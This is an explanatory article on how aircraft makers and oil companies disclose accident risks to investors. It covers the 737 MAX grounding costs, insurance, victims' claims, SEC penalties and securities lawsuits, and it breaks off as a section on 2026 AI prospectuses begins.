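Boeing and Airbus sell their aircraft to airlines, so their worst accidents usually happen while another company is operating the product, whereas Transocean owned and crewed the Deepwater Horizon. Hundreds of aircraft may share a design, and if a crash reveals a fault in it, regulators can ground the whole fleet. The maker must then compensate airlines for aircraft they cannot fly, and it earns nothing from new ones it cannot deliver. After two crashes led regulators to ground the 737 MAX, Boeing put a figure on most of these losses within a year. Its earlier risk factors had given investors little idea that such losses were possible.

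### A fault shared by a whole fleet

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both cases a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software, installed on every MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, did not let it fly again until November 2020.

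In December 2018, between the two MAX crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. Investors did not see this estimate until a congressional committee published it a year later.

In January 2019, Boeing reported record results for 2018 and issued a forecast for the year ahead (Boeing, 2019). It had delivered 256 MAX aircraft in 2018, 111 of them in the last quarter. Each delivery increased both revenue and the number of aircraft that a grounding would affect.

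Boeing (2019) reported a record 806 deliveries in 2018. Deliveries fell to 380 in 2019, according to AVweb's *Boeing*. Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price when they receive it, so revenue fell immediately. In the last quarter of 2019, the commercial aircraft division took in $7.5 billion, down from $17.3 billion a year earlier. Companies do not record an accounting charge for sales they have not made. Some of these sales were only delayed, since Boeing still had orders worth $463 billion, but it had to pay its workers and suppliers in the meantime.

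Airbus delivered a record number of aircraft in 2019. Chemical producers and offshore drillers lost value when a competitor had an accident, because investors expected stricter rules for the whole industry. An aircraft maker may suffer from stricter certification too, but airlines that lose confidence in its competitor have few other makers to buy from.

### The risk factors before and after

Boeing's 10-K for 2017, published about eight months before the Lion Air crash, lists 21 risk factors, none of them about crashes or groundings. The word "accident" does not appear in them, and "safety" appears only in the name of a law. The closest warning is that an aircraft's failure to meet "performance or reliability requirements" could disrupt operations, raise costs or lower revenues. A reader would probably take this to mean a problem such as an engine burning too much fuel, rather than a crash.

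Boeing gave more space to a narrower risk than to the possibility that its best-selling airliner might have a dangerous fault. A separate risk factor explained in detail that customers might withhold certain payments if a satellite stopped working properly within 15 years.

Boeing listed its warning about insurance seventeenth, saying that its cover might not be enough for all claims and that it might have to bear "substantial costs". It gave no policy limit or deductible. Its examples of products that might be hard to insure included missile systems and border security systems, but airliners appeared only under the broad phrase "aircraft technologies".

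By the time Boeing published its 10-K for 2019, the MAX had been grounded for more than ten months, and the grounding had become a central subject of the report. Investors now wanted to know how long it would last and what it would cost, rather than be warned that it could happen. The accounts were more useful for this than the risk factors.

The door-plug accident of January 2024 was different because it resulted from how Boeing had built one aircraft. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that workers had not put back the bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for about three weeks and then restricted production of the 737.

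Boeing's 10-K for 2025 refers to this accident by name. In it, Boeing says that it slowed production and postponed planned increases to improve quality, and that this significantly affected its finances. Boeing wants to raise 737 production to 47 a month in 2026, but it needs the FAA's agreement. These details help investors because they show how a regulator can limit sales long after an accident. In the heading of the same risk factor, Boeing now says that its business depends on making sure every aircraft "conforms to exacting specifications", words that were absent in 2017.

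Other changes are smaller. "Accidents involving our products" is now listed among the reasons governments might investigate the company. The insurance warning is almost the same as in 2017 and still gives no amounts, but its list of products now includes spacecraft and weapons. The risk factors describe a panel failure that killed nobody, but they no longer mention the possibility of a grounding or the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, which killed 346 people and stopped the whole MAX fleet for twenty months. Boeing seems to update its warnings to cover whatever problem is affecting production at the time.

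Boeing has also published an annual report from its chief aerospace safety officer since 2022, outside its securities filings. In the 2025 edition, Boeing (2025) says it carried out more than 20 reviews of whether its designs met safety requirements in production, and that over 1,000 employees had joined a programme to promote its safety management system. These figures measure effort, and investors cannot use them to tell whether a serious fault remains, just as they could not with the injury rates that Transocean used to judge its safety record.

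### What the MAX grounding cost

In January 2020 Boeing put the total cost at more than $18 billion. The table breaks this down by type and adds later payments to victims and the government.

| Cost | Amount | When Boeing gave a figure | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions to airlines | $8.3 billion for 2019, after insurance | From July 2019 | Deducted from revenue at once |
| Higher cost of building the 737 | $6.3 billion added in 2019 | Each quarter of 2019 | Spread over later deliveries |
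| Abnormal production costs | $4 billion, later $5 billion | January 2020, before most had arisen | Charged as they arose |
| Compensation funds for families | $500 million, then $444.5 million | On agreement with prosecutors in 2021 and 2025 | Charged when agreed or shortly before |
| Private settlements with families | Mostly confidential | No total published | Largely covered by insurance |
| Criminal fines | $487.2 million in two equal parts | On agreement with prosecutors | Charged when agreed or shortly before |

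The 2019 figures for concessions and production costs come from Aviation Week's *BOEING*. Boeing also paid the SEC a $200 million civil penalty over its statements about the MAX.

Boeing gave airlines concessions for grounded or late aircraft, in cash, discounts or services. For several months it gave no estimate of their cost. In April 2019 it withdrew its financial forecast for the year because it did not know when the MAX would fly again. It recorded $5.6 billion for concessions in July and added $2.6 billion in January 2020 (Boeing, 2020). The fleet was still grounded both times, so Boeing's managers had to assume a date for its return and predict the outcome of negotiations with dozens of airlines.

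Fortune (2020) reported that some analysts thought the January charge was too low. One of them wrote that investors had expected Boeing's new chief executive to report as much bad news as possible at once. But the estimate held up well. Boeing (2020) reported no material change to it in April 2020, and the further charge for the whole of 2020 was about $500 million. Boeing may have been lucky, because the pandemic left airlines with more aircraft than they needed and weakened their claims for lost flights. Still, its experience is evidence that a company can make a useful estimate while an accident's consequences are still unfolding.

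Boeing expected insurers to cover $500 million of its roughly $8.8 billion in concessions for 2019, or about 6 percent. Shareholders could not have predicted that share from the statement that Boeing "maintained insurance for certain risks." Some aviation policies cover a maker's liability to airlines after a grounding, but usually up to a much lower limit than for deaths and injuries. If Boeing had published both limits in 2017, investors could have seen that it would bear most of the cost of a long grounding itself.

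Boeing could afford the cost of the grounding. In mid-2019, more than three months after the grounding began, outside shareholders' stock was worth $204.8 billion, according to the cover of Boeing's 10-K for that year. The cost known by January 2020 was about 9 percent of this. But Boeing had been paying out a lot of cash. In December 2017 its board had approved a plan to buy back up to $18 billion of shares, almost exactly what the grounding was later expected to cost. Boeing ended share repurchases in March 2020. Its debt rose from $11.1 billion at the end of 2017 to $54.1 billion at the end of 2025, although the pandemic, a strike and trouble with other aircraft also contributed.

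The door-plug accident cost Boeing much less. Boeing's *Segment and Revenue Information* shows that it deducted $443 million from revenue in 2024 for concessions to 737 MAX customers, or about $2.6 million for each of the 171 grounded aircraft. The short grounding helped Boeing estimate this amount within one quarter. Slower production probably cost far more, but Boeing's risk factors give no separate figure for it.

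### How programme accounting spreads the cost

Boeing uses programme accounting to work out its profit on each airliner it delivers. It estimates the revenue and cost of a large group of aircraft, called the accounting quantity, and uses the average rather than what each aircraft cost to build. This spreads the extra cost of a new model's early aircraft across the group. Those aircraft cost much more than later ones because workers are still learning and the factory needs new tools. Boeing must predict sales, prices and costs years ahead, and it warns in its 10-K that different assumptions could produce materially different profits.

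Suppose a maker expects to deliver another 1,000 jets at $50 million each, and to spend $45 million on each. Its expected profit is $5 million a jet, or $5 billion in total. A grounding then slows the factory and adds $2 billion to the cost of building them:

$2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million per jet.

The expected profit falls to $3 million a jet. If the maker delivers 200 jets that year, it reports $400 million less profit than it otherwise would have. The other $1.6 billion will reduce its profits in later years, when few readers will connect the lower margin with the accident.

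But if the extra cost were $6 billion, the maker would expect to lose $1 billion on the remaining jets and would have to record that amount immediately, as a "reach-forward loss". Boeing recorded one of $4.9 billion in 2025 on the 777X, a large airliner that is years late. A very expensive accident can therefore lead to no separate charge if the model is profitable enough, but the maker must immediately record the full cost of a smaller setback to a model with no expected profit.

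The 737 was profitable enough to absorb the total cost increase of $6.3 billion. Aviation Week's *Boeing Reports First Annual Financial Loss In A Generation* gives the programme's accounting basis as 3,100 aircraft, so the increase comes to about $2 million per aircraft. Boeing had announced it in quarterly stages, and even specialist journalists reported different totals. This article gives $5.2 billion, while the magazine's other summary gives $6.3 billion.

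Boeing could not spread the cost of stopping the factory in the same way. It suspended MAX production in January 2020 and expected to restart slowly. Accounting rules require companies to expense the cost of an unusually idle factory in the period when it arises, so Boeing announced an estimate of about $4 billion in "abnormal production costs" in advance but recorded the costs only as they arose. By April it had raised the estimate to about $5 billion because it expected the pandemic to slow the restart. Boeing (2021) reported another $468 million of these costs for the fourth quarter of 2020.

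The first three rows of the table total $18.6 billion, using the original $4 billion estimate. Boeing deducted only the $8.3 billion for concessions in full in 2019, as a reduction in revenue. Its net loss that year was $636 million, partly because its defence and services businesses made money. An investor who judged the accident costs by the net loss would have missed nearly all of them. Boeing published the other amounts in its earnings releases, but readers had to know that costs not included in the 2019 loss would reduce later profits.

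### Claims by victims and who can be made to pay

In its 10-K for 2019, Boeing said that it could not reasonably estimate a range of losses from lawsuits and investigations beyond what its insurance would cover. Companies often say this about lawsuits, and in this case the uncertainty was real.

An international treaty, the Montreal Convention of 1999, governs what airlines owe passengers on most international journeys. Since December 2024, an airline has had to pay proven damages of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (about $200,000) per passenger, regardless of fault. It must also pay damages above that amount unless it can prove that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can then try to recover the money from the aircraft maker.

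The treaty does not limit what the maker owes. Families can sue it under ordinary product liability law, often in the United States, where awards are high. Makers often ask American judges to send such cases to the country where the crash happened, as Union Carbide successfully did after Bhopal. In 2021 Boeing instead accepted liability for compensatory damages from the Ethiopian crash and agreed that families could pursue their claims in Illinois, which left only the amounts in dispute.

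These vary enormously. Early settlements with Lion Air families were reportedly at least $1.2 million per victim. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of one woman killed in the Ethiopian crash. Applying each figure to all 346 deaths gives

346 × $1.2 million ≈ $0.4 billion

346 × $28.45 million ≈ $9.8 billion.

The true total is certainly well below the higher number, because most families settled and one jury award is not typical. But the range is wide enough to explain why Boeing did not publish an estimate. It also means victims' claims could in principle have cost as much as the concessions to airlines. Boeing could still have published its liability limit, which would have shown shareholders how much of that range its insurers would cover.

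The two government settlements are easier to count. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to end a criminal case over what it had told the FAA about the MAX software. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, which largely overlapped with the concessions in Boeing's accounts, so adding the full $2.5 billion to the $18 billion would count much of it twice. The new costs were a $243.6 million fine and $500 million for victims' families. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a second agreement in 2025 required another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the families.

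No single insurer would accept all the liability of a large aircraft maker, so brokers divide each policy among many insurers, each of which takes a percentage. An insurer with 5 percent of a $1 billion policy would pay up to $50 million. The same insurers often cover airlines as well, so one crash can lead to claims on both the airline's policy and the maker's. The insurers may pay victims' families first and settle later how to divide the cost. Sharing policies this way spreads losses across the industry, somewhat as the nuclear pool does. But aircraft makers do not owe a set payment after a competitor's accident, only possibly higher premiums at the next renewal.

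Congress has given special protection from accident lawsuits only to makers of small aircraft. By the 1980s, lawsuits over old private planes had become so costly that Cessna stopped making its piston-engined models. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against the maker once an aircraft is more than 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. Each new part has its own 18-year period, and a maker that knowingly misled the FAA about a relevant fault loses the protection.

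Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much a nuclear operator owes, the Act limits how long a maker is liable. A maker can therefore estimate how many of its aircraft could still lead to claims from the number under 18 years old. Boeing has no comparable federal protection for its airliners. In November 2025 a 34-year-old MD-11 cargo jet crashed in Louisville, Kentucky. Boeing took over responsibility for the model when it bought the jet's designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Boeing's exposure therefore includes aircraft that no longer appear in its delivery figures.

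### Airbus's registration document

Airbus lists its shares in Europe and reports under European rules, which require a company to sort its risk factors into a few categories and put the most material ones first in each. American companies do not have to rank theirs, so Transocean could list operating hazards fourteenth and Boeing could list insurance seventeenth.

Airbus' *Universal Registration Document 2023* (2024) groups risks into four categories: geopolitical and financial; business and operations; legal and regulatory; and environment, human rights, and health and safety. It also has separate sections on insurance, lawsuits, and aviation and product safety. Investors can therefore find accident-related material more easily than in Boeing's 10-K, where the insurance warning is now listed among the financing risks.

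Airbus covers the subject only briefly, however. Its section on insurance takes up less than a page and its section on aviation and product safety about two, compared with 22 pages on climate change. Airbus has to report on climate change in great detail, but no rule requires a similar account of how a fault could ground its fleet. Airbus' *Safe Harbour Statement* (2026) directs investors to a board report published in February 2026 for the company's current risk factors.

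In November 2025, a few months before that report, Airbus also dealt with a fault shared by many aircraft. It told airlines to change the software on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after a jet suddenly lost height in flight. Airbus had concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. The recall was the largest in the company's history, and according to Oninvest (2026), its chief executive told staff that learning from it was crucial.

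Most of the aircraft only had to go back to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, and airlines were soon flying nearly normally. The recall affected many times more aircraft than the MAX grounding but did far less financial damage. The number of aircraft with a fault is therefore a poor guide to its cost unless investors also know how long the repair will take. Neither company could have predicted the repair time for an unknown fault, but both could estimate the cost of each month without deliveries of their main model.

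### Air India: an accident without an established cause

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the first fatal crash of a 787, which had been in service for more than thirteen years.

Boeing offered its condolences and support for the investigation, and left questions about the cause to the Indian authorities. Under international rules, the country leading an investigation controls what participants may release. A preliminary report in July found that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off, but did not establish why. It did not recommend any action to other operators of that aircraft type. Airbus had not built the plane and had no part in the inquiry.

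Boeing's 10-K for 2025, filed seven months after the 787 crash, did not name the crash in its risk factors. This is easier to defend than its silence about groundings in general. Regulators had not grounded the 787, and the preliminary report had not identified a fault in its design. Families had already begun to sue, but a lawsuit does not show that the company was at fault. A prominent warning could have led investors to think that Boeing knew of a design fault.

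An aircraft maker can estimate the costs of an accident while the investigation is still open. Boeing recorded the first $5.6 billion of MAX concessions in July 2019, three months before Indonesian investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash (Boeing, 2019). Boeing could also have told shareholders whether its insurance was likely to cover the families' claims after the 787 crash, and how much grounding the model would cost per month, without saying what caused the crash.

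## What courts and the SEC have penalised in companies' statements about safety

BP and Boeing paid large penalties to the SEC because they reassured investors after an accident while their own staff had worse information. Investors have had much less success with claims about what companies said before an accident. A company's lawyers may worry that if it tells shareholders more about accidents, investors will sue over whatever it says, but the cases so far justify only part of that worry.

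### BP's 5,000 barrels a day

Nine days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP filed a Form 6-K, which foreign companies use to report important news to American investors. BP said there the well was leaking an estimated "up to" 5,000 barrels of oil a day, and repeated the figure in a filing the next day. In a third filing, on 4 May 2010, BP attributed the figure to a government agency.

According to the SEC (2012), BP had at least five calculations, estimates or sets of data pointing to a much higher rate when it made the first two filings, and at least six by the third. The highest potential rate was 146,000 barrels a day. Khuzami (2012), then the SEC's director of enforcement, said that 5,000 barrels a day was at the low end of many of BP's own analyses. BP executives defended that estimate in public during May and dismissed higher outside estimates as scaremongering. In August a group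 of government and academic experts put the rate at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day, but BP never corrected its filings.

The rate mattered to shareholders because a larger spill would cost BP more. BP's charge for 2010 came to about $8,300 a barrel. At that price, an 87-day spill at the rate BP had stated would have cost

87 × 5,000 × $8,300 ≈ $3.6 billion,

less than a tenth of the $40.9 billion BP actually charged. This is a crude estimate, since some costs do not rise in proportion to the oil, but the Clean Water Act does set its maximum civil penalty by the barrel. An investor who believed BP in early May could reasonably have thought the dividend was safe. BP suspended it in June.

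The SEC charged BP with fraud, and in November 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million, the third-largest penalty in the agency's history. BP (2012) said it would pay in instalments over three years. The penalty was only 1.3 percent of the charge BP recorded in its accounts for 2010. BP's shareholders bore the penalty, although the SEC planned to pass the money to investors the fraud had harmed.

BP could probably have avoided the case by reporting that its estimates ranged from 5,000 barrels a day to more than 100,000 and that it did not yet know which was right. That would have alarmed investors, with good reason.

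### Ludlow v. BP: the price of a hidden risk

BP had also said a lot about safety before the spill. An explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 had killed 15 workers, and in January 2007 an independent panel published recommendations for improving safety. Shareholders later sued BP under Rule 10b-5 over three groups of statements:

- BP reported several times between November 2007 and March 2010 that it was making progress on the panel's recommendations.
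- From February 2009, BP described a new operating system that would standardise safety across all its businesses. The shareholders alleged that BP had left out an important exception, because the system did not govern sites owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon.
- In two plans filed with the Interior Department in 2009, BP described its ability to respond to a catastrophic deepwater spill. The shareholders alleged that it had no adequate equipment or contingency plans.

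The plaintiffs wanted to sue as a class, so that one case would settle the claims of everyone who had bought shares in a given period. Few small investors can afford to sue alone. A court will normally certify such a class only if the plaintiffs can measure damages in a way that works for all its members.

The usual measure of damages is how much each buyer overpaid because of the false statement. Shareholders who had bought before the spill asked for far more. They argued that BP owed them for the fall in the share price that the spill caused, because BP had hidden a risk and the spill was that risk coming true.

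In *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.* (Higginbotham, 2015), the Fifth Circuit appeals court refused to certify a class of BP shareholders because their model for calculating damages could not separate two kinds of investor. The court illustrated the difference with a hypothetical in which the true risk of a major spill was 2 percent but BP's statements implied 0.5 percent. A cautious pension fund that refuses any catastrophe risk above 1 percent would not have bought the shares if it had known the true risk, so its whole loss might count as damages. A bolder fund might have bought them anyway at a slightly lower price, so compensating it for the whole fall in the share price would give it a windfall.

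The court's second reason was that these shareholders claimed they would have sold because of the risk itself, whatever the price. Shareholders can normally sue as a group because courts presume that they all relied on the market price, which reflects any public misinformation. The shareholders' claim weakened that presumption.

The same percentages can be used to work out how little the bolder fund could recover. Suppose, with invented prices, that a share is worth $60 without a spill and $30 after one. Investors who think the risk is 0.5 percent should pay

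0.995 × $60 + 0.005 × $30 = $59.85.

If investors know the probability of a spill is 2 percent, they should pay $59.40 a share. If they paid $59.85 because the company understated that probability, they overpaid by 45 cents a share, but a spill would cost them almost $30. The true overpayment could be larger if learning about the risk would also have made investors doubt the managers. Still, the rarer the accident, the less investors overpay when a company understates the accident's probability. Private lawsuits therefore give companies little reason to be careful about the probabilities of very rare disasters.

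The Fifth Circuit did let investors who bought after the spill began sue as a class. They argued that they had overpaid because BP's false figure for the flow rate kept the share price too high until the truth came out. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2016, and BP settled with these investors for $175 million later that year. Commentary in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, concluded that the ruling had essentially ended "hidden risk" class claims in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas and Louisiana, where much of the American oil and chemical industry operates.

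### Boeing's directors and its assurances between the crashes

Shareholders can avoid having to measure an overpayment by suing the directors on the company's behalf, in which case any money goes to the company. In Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, directors act in bad faith if they make no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this the Caremark doctrine, after a 1996 decision. Plaintiffs rarely won such claims until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. Three people had died after a listeria outbreak in its products, and its board had no food safety committee.

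In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, let a similar claim over the 737 MAX go ahead. The plaintiffs alleged that Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, had no channel for internal complaints to reach it, and did not regularly discuss safety until after the second crash, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026). Zurn had to accept these allegations as true at that stage. She also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the directors ignored red flags between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021).

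Directors had publicly claimed credit for specific steps to monitor safety that, according to the shareholders, the board had never taken. Zurn treated this as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to create a safety ombudsman for five years.

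A year later the SEC penalised Boeing for two statements. In November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that emphasised evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance and said the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then, an internal safety board had decided that the flight-control software, known as MCAS, posed an "airplane safety issue". According to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), the board decided this because repeated activations put a heavy workload on the crew, who might have little time before they lost the aircraft. Boeing had already begun to redesign the software but did not mention this in the press release.

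The second statement came about six weeks after the Ethiopian crash. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification. According to the SEC (2022), he knew of information that cast doubt on parts of the process. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

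The SEC found Boeing only negligent. Negligence is enough for the SEC to penalise a company under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, but private investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove more than that. The SEC can therefore penalise a company for a reassurance that its managers simply failed to check. Boeing's penalty was only about 1 percent of the $18 billion it expected the grounding to cost.

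BP and Boeing both made these statements after an accident, when managers are under the most pressure to sound confident and their staff are producing estimates and safety findings that can prove them wrong. A statement about an unlikely future accident is harder to prove false, because the company may have no internal evidence that contradicts it.

### Warning of a risk that has already occurred

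A warning can also mislead investors if the event it describes has already happened. Companies usually write in their risk factors that something "could" or "may" happen, and readers will assume that it hasn't happened yet. Courts have mainly considered this in cases about data leaks and ordinary business setbacks, but a company that warns of explosions or dangerous design faults could face the same claim.

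In March 2018 Google discovered that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over those reports, because Alphabet had implied that such a privacy failure was only a possibility. Google had fixed the fault before the first report, but the court held that the fault could still matter to investors. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million in 2024.

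Facebook warned in its 10-K for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. It had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2023 because Facebook had presented the improper access itself as hypothetical. One judge dissented on this point. The Supreme Court heard arguments in the case in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

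Other appeals courts have been more lenient. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a medical device maker had already decided to drop a distributor when it warned that losing distributors could hurt its sales. The Third Circuit held that the warning was about lower sales, and sales had not yet fallen when the company gave it. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), reasoning that risk factors concern the future and are not meant to tell investors about harm the company is already suffering. That decision is unpublished, which limits its force as a precedent.

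Suppose a chemical plant leaks toxic gas, but the wind carries it away from the nearest town. In its next 10-K, the company warns that a leak "could occur" and "could harm our business". If the leak is material, the Ninth Circuit would probably find "could occur" misleading, since a leak already had occurred. The Third Circuit might accept the whole warning, because the leak has not yet harmed the business.

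The company can easily protect itself by writing that leaks "have occurred and could occur again". That would be true, but investors would not learn from it whether the company had spilled a few litres inside a building or narrowly avoided another Bhopal. A near miss, such as when a safety valve fails but a second one holds, is not a leak, so a company could argue that its warning is not misleading even under the Ninth Circuit's approach. Yet investors could learn more about the chance of a disaster from that failure than from several small spills.

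### Macquarie v. Moab: saying nothing at all

A company can avoid giving a misleading warning by giving none. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals where customers stored products including a high-sulphur heavy fuel oil. In 2016 the UN shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. The company did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were using less of its storage, partly because the market for that oil had shrunk, and its shares fell about 41 percent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that Item 303 had required the company to disclose the threat.

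The Supreme Court ruled against Moab in 2024 because Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover pure omissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. The court did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover silence.

On this reasoning, Boeing's failure to mention crashes or groundings in its risk factors for 2017 would not by itself support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). BP's shareholders had a stronger basis for a claim because the company had described a safety system for all its businesses. If that system did not govern contractors' rigs, the description was a half-truth.

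### The Boeing suits of 2026

The shareholder suit against Boeing over the January 2024 door-plug accident will test how far ordinary promises about safety can support a claim. Rhode Island's state treasurer leads the shareholders, according to the Daily Record's *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). They challenge about 40 statements, including assurances that safety was Boeing's top priority and that employees could speak up about problems (Stempel, *Une cour d'appel américaine a rejeté le recours collectif contre Boeing*). Boeing had also committed to eliminating "traveled work", in which aircraft move down the assembly line with jobs unfinished, but the shareholders allege that the practice continued and led to the accident. Boeing's shares fell 8 percent on the first trading day after the accident.

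Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, let the claims over all the statements proceed and certified a class in March 2025. The Fourth Circuit reversed the certification in July 2026. The shareholders' economist, Chad Coffman, had also built the damages model in the BP case. He said he would measure how much investors had overpaid, but listed several possible methods without choosing one. The court dismissed this as "a series of maybes, perhapses and what ifs", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation* (2026). The court also doubted that statements on different subjects over three years could all have concealed the same truth.

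On 28 October, the full court refused to rehear the case (Perera, 2026, *Full 4th Circ. Won't Rehear Boeing Investor Class Ruling*). The suit is back with Brinkema without a certified class, and no court has decided whether any of Boeing's statements were false. Cleary Gottlieb, whose lawyers often defend companies, expects the ruling to make it harder for investors to base class claims on general safety promises. BFA Law, which represents investors, points out that other courts have repeatedly accepted the overpayment method, including one in Illinois that is hearing another class action against Boeing.

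The Illinois class action over the two MAX crashes is also unsettled. The shareholders won class certification (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*), and the Seventh Circuit agreed in May to review that decision (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*, 2026). In mid-November the shareholders were still arguing that the court could not hear the appeal (Perera, *Boeing Investors Say 7th Circ. Can't Hear Class Cert. Appeal*, 2026).

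In March 2026 Manish Shah, a federal judge in Illinois, ruled on a separate suit by a retirement fund. The fund had already challenged 89 statements and had added 251 about the door plug, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action*. Shah dismissed the claims over most of the 89, including general praise of the aircraft's safety and of Boeing's values, largely because the statements were too vague or were "puffery", the legal term for promotional talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. He also dismissed the claims over all 251 new statements, many for the same reason and the rest because the fund had not adequately alleged that they were false or that Boeing knew they were.

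Claims about one group of statements survived because the statements were specific. Boeing had said that existing procedures were adequate for flight crews to deal with the MAX's software malfunction. The fund alleged that, before the chief executive made such statements himself, he had helped prepare a bulletin identifying the malfunction as a safety issue and had been briefed on it. Shah found these allegations enough to support a strong inference that he and Boeing had known the procedures were inadequate or had been reckless about whether they were.

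His ruling suggests that vague promises are legally safe, but Judge Brinkema let claims over similar promises proceed in Virginia. The SEC had also penalised Boeing for the general statement that the MAX was as safe as any other aircraft. The timing may explain the SEC's decision. Boeing said this a month after a crash and just after its own staff had found a safety problem, so even a general assurance implied that it knew of nothing seriously wrong.

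Unlike the 2021 suit, a second Delaware suit was dismissed by Zurn in August 2026. It claimed that Boeing's directors had ignored dozens of red flags before the door-plug accident. By then the board had a safety committee and received regular reports, and Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* notes that 95 pages of the complaint described those reports. Zurn wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized", as quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*. Three state pension plans have asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the case, according to Corso (2026) in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*.

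Internal safety reports protected Boeing's directors in Delaware, but in Illinois an internal bulletin helped the fund argue that the chief executive knew of the problem. A company that wants this protection has to accept that investors may later compare its internal reports with what it told them.

### Do the cases reward vagueness?

A drilling company could write in its annual report that "an accident could materially harm our business", or that "our safety system now covers every rig we use". The first statement will remain true whatever happens, but investors can show that the second is false by finding one rig the system does not cover. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the first, and after *Macquarie* may prefer to write nothing about the safety system. Investors then learn less about the precautions that might help them tell careful drillers from careless ones.

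Specific warnings also protect a company. The safe harbour for forecasts requires "meaningful" cautionary language, and courts can find that a standard list of warnings does not qualify. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004) shareholders sued a medical products company that had missed its forecasts. They alleged that it had closed low-cost factories and had to destroy several batches of a product after a sterility failure, yet had left its standard warnings unchanged. The Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss the case, because the company might have omitted the risks that it considered most important. A warning about the factory closures and the sterility failure would have given it a much stronger defence.

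Specific disclosure also reduces the damages that investors can claim. In the example of the $60 share, if the company had disclosed the 2 percent risk, the share would have sold at $59.40 and buyers would have had no overpayment to recover. Courts usually treat an estimate of this kind as an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it was reached, so a company is safer from liability if it publishes its assumptions and doubts along with the number.

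Cautionary language does not protect a company that makes a false statement about the present, such as a claim that a safety system is already in place. A specific warning may lower the share price immediately, while a lawsuit is only a possibility. Managers who expect to leave before any accident may prefer a vague warning, even if a specific one would be better for the company.

Even so, BP and Boeing were penalised for reassuring investors, not for disclosing too much about a hazard. Stating a policy limit or a deductible carries much less legal risk than claiming to be safe, because the company can check the number against its insurance contract before it files. To avoid a half-truth, the company would still have to state any important conditions, such as BP's possible claim on Transocean's cover.

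## The first frontier AI prospectuses: SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic went public within six months of each other in 2026, and both had to warn investors that their products could harm large numbers of people. SpaceX builds rockets and owns xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells little else. The law is stricter about omissions from a prospectus than about omissions from a 10-K, so both companies had a stronger legal reason to describe their risks than Boeing had in its 10-K for 2017.

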